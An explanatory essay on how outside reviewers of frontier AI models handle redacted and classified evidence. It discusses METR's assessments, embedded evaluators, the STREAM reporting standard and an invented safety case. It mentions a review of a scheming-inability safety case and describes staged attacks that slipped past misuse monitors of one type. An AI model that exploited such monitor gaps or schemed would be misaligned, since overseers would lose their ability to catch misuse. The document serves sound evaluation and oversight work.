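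In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR explained that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this and to say whether a finding depended on redacted evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

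Liam Byrne, chairman of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. On 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The redactions protected commercial secrets that could help rival developers, not information about weapons. A company holding attack plans would have a better reason to refuse, but a legislature would be no better able to check the result.

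The same assessment shows the danger of letting the reviewed company write the summary. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, though the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but judged that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

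OpenAI had long let outside teams test early versions of its models, and for GPT-5 it arranged external tests in areas that included deception and hacking. Sato, of METR, listed the kinds of material redacted from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the redactions had not affected the conclusions.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had promised. The agreements are too recent to judge by results. A narrow scope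 could weaken a review more than redactions do, because readers can see where text was redacted but cannot see which questions were out of scope.

Embedded reviewers also give thieves another target. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. The strictest is close to need to know without a clearance: only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers nevertheless stole one of METR's access keys in March 2026, although it opened only public models. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security (METR, 2026). If reviewers read hazardous evidence only on the developer's computers, a break-in at the evaluator exposes much less.

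### What a developer can publish safely

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, argues that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on experts' private judgement. She is concerned that the science of losing control of AI is immature, so auditors have few settled claims to verify. Her argument is harder to apply to weapons evidence, but a developer can leave out the dangerous answers and still show how it reached its conclusion.

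A review can nearly always publish the structure of the argument. The six outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case complained that the company had not defined "severe harm", explained which tools and safeguards belonged to the system it was assessing, or justified how long the conclusion would remain valid. A developer could settle these points in public for a weapons safety case too.

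When evidence must stay restricted, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that the developer say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. Readers can then see which claims rest on something they cannot check. The paper also advises reviewers to list the ways a system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, so that the developer's assumptions don't steer them. In the review, two people each examined one branch of the argument and then criticised the other's work.

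Their review took about four person-months. Six people working full time could do that much work in about three weeks, within the government's 30-day window, but the team left open whether a faster review would work. The team also had little contact with DeepMind. With closer contact, it might have rejected the safety case early and asked for the missing material before spending more time on it.

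STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, which the team refined with comments from 23 experts, and reports can earn full, half or no credit on each. They include:

- the threat that the test is meant to measure, and the scores that would rule the danger in or out;
- the number of questions, the method of grading, and how far the graders agreed;
- the version of the model, and which safeguards were active;
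- average and best scores, the uncertainty around them, and a comparison with people;
- any notable disagreement about what the results mean.

None of this shows an attacker how to do anything. The standard also calls for a sample question, which is more sensitive. In the team's invented example, the developer blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps but leaves the structure of the task visible. The developer also gives the approximate length of each missing passage and says that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. This shows a reader how demanding the test is without revealing the answer.

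Under the STREAM reporting standard, a developer loses no credit for giving a hazardous detail to an independent party instead of printing it. But a vague statement from that party could hide a serious gap, so the party should say what it read and what it checked. STREAM measures only how well a developer reports a test, so a bad test can score full marks if the report is frank enough for readers to see that it is bad. The first version covers question sets and is not sufficient for uplift trials or red-teaming.

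### A safety case with four claims

An invented example can show how the arrangements fit together. A company wants to release a model and makes four claims:

1. The model gives no more help with a nuclear weapon than public sources do.
2. It raises a novice's score on a biological attack plan by less than 10 points out of 100.
3. It cannot break into a well-defended network without expert help.
4. The company's monitoring would catch serious attempts at misuse.

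Two of the review panel's seven members already hold clearances that cover nuclear secrets. The other five, two of them foreign, have passed a background check like the one for pathogen laboratory workers. Before the work starts, the company and the panel agree on an adjudicator, perhaps a retired judge with a technical adviser, to settle disputes over the company's own material. "Controlled" evidence here is unclassified material that people may read only under the contract's rules.

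| Evidence | Status and readers | What the public version says | Who settles disputes | When secrecy lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: specialists' questions, the model's answers and the marks | Classified; the two cleared members | A verdict and an unclassified statement | Energy Department | No automatic date |
| Nuclear: warning signs used by the company's filter | Controlled; whole panel, if NNSA agrees | How the filter performed, with the number of test prompts | NNSA | When the company and NNSA replace the list, if NNSA agrees |
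| Biological: trial design, threshold and scores | Public | Everything | Not needed | Never secret |
| Biological: attack plans and conversations | Controlled; whole panel, in a reading room | Counts, grader agreement and one redacted example | Adjudicator | Review every two years |
| Cyber: unpatched flaws | Controlled; two members and the software's maintainers | How many, how serious and how many fixed | Adjudicator | 30 days after a fix |
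| Cyber: result on the government's benchmark | Classified; the two cleared members | Above or below the threshold, if the agency agrees | The agency | When the agency retires the benchmark |
| Monitoring: detection rates in staged attacks | Public | Overall rate and the worst rate for any type of attack | Adjudicator | Never secret |
| Monitoring: missed attacks and filter settings | Controlled; three members at the company's offices | Number of misses and a date for the repair | Adjudicator | When the company has repaired or replaced the filter |

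The panel writes the public version. The company can correct factual errors and ask for cuts, but it cannot draft the summary. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes giving companies a structured chance to correct mistakes but no undue influence over the conclusions.

For the nuclear claim, NNSA's specialists question the model in a classified setting, as they did with Claude. The uncleared members first send a list of questions about the method and advice on getting the model's best work. If the two cleared members then split their votes on whether the evidence supports the claim, neither can describe the answers that divided them, so the other five members would have to choose a side without knowing what those answers were.

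Before anyone opens the file, the panel can agree with the Energy Department on a short list of reasons for dissent. These might be that the tests covered too little, that the testers did not get the model's best performance, or that the model's answers were worrying. A dissenter picks one, and officials cannot reword it because they approved the wording before they knew the vote. The company must then treat the claim as unproven until a third cleared person has read the file. The reason will still give little detail, and the department keeps control of everything else, including evidence of its own mistakes. These limits are a reason to keep this part of the review small.

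The biological claim depends on a trial that the company paid for, so no official can classify it. The company gave 120 novices a search engine and another 120 both a search engine and the model. The first group scored 35 on average and the second scored 41. The company could truthfully announce an uplift of 6 points, which is below the threshold of 10.

Any reader can check this from the published sample sizes and spread of scores. If the standard deviation is 20 points in each group, the standard error of the difference is 20 × √(2/120), or about 2.6 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 11 points, so the trial has not ruled out an uplift above the threshold. With the same averages, the company would have needed about 193 people in each group to rule it out. The four numbers used in this check are harmless, so an outsider can find the weakness if the company publishes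 them.

The panel can find other faults only in the reading room. A random sample of conversations might show that a fifth of the participants gave up after three questions, so the trial underestimated what a persistent person could do. The panel can publish that count. If the company objected, the adjudicator would ask whether the passage would help an attacker and whether removing it would change what a reader concludes. The passage can stay if both answers are no, but if both are yes, it needs a substitute that reveals the weakness without revealing the method.

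The two-year review assesses whether public models now give the same help as the plans. All seven panel members can read the plans, because a larger panel is less likely to miss a flaw. They can read the plans only in one room, which reduces the extra risk of a leak from having more readers.

The cyber claim includes 14 unpatched flaws that the model found while the company was testing it. Maintainers get the details immediately, and the panel publishes each flaw 30 days after the fix. If a maintainer has not acted within 90 days, the adjudicator decides whether to extend the secrecy, because otherwise the company could use the maintainer's delay to keep the evidence secret indefinitely.

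The agency reports that the model fell below the threshold on its classified benchmark. The cleared members can confirm which version the agency tested and whether the model's safeguards were off. But nobody outside can judge the benchmark, so the panel gives the result less weight, much as the nuclear commission must with evidence that a party could not see. The claim must rest mainly on tests the company can describe in public.

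The company's staff tested the monitoring claim by staging 400 attacks, 50 of each of eight types. The monitors caught 372, or 93 percent. But 22 of the 28 misses involved one type of attack. The monitors caught only 56 percent of attacks of that type and more than 98 percent of the rest.

The company wants to remove the breakdown because it would tell attackers which method to use. The panel agrees not to name the type, but insists on publishing the worst rate, 56 percent, and the date by which the company must fix the fault. Omitting that rate would hide the most important finding and leave only a reassuring average. Three panel members work at the company's offices, so they can watch the repair and rerun the test. Once the repair succeeds, the panel can name the type.

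The panel's verdicts also need to expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. If the company changed the filter, the monitoring verdict would lapse even if the model stayed the same. A new version of the model would suspend all four verdicts until the panel decided which tests to repeat.
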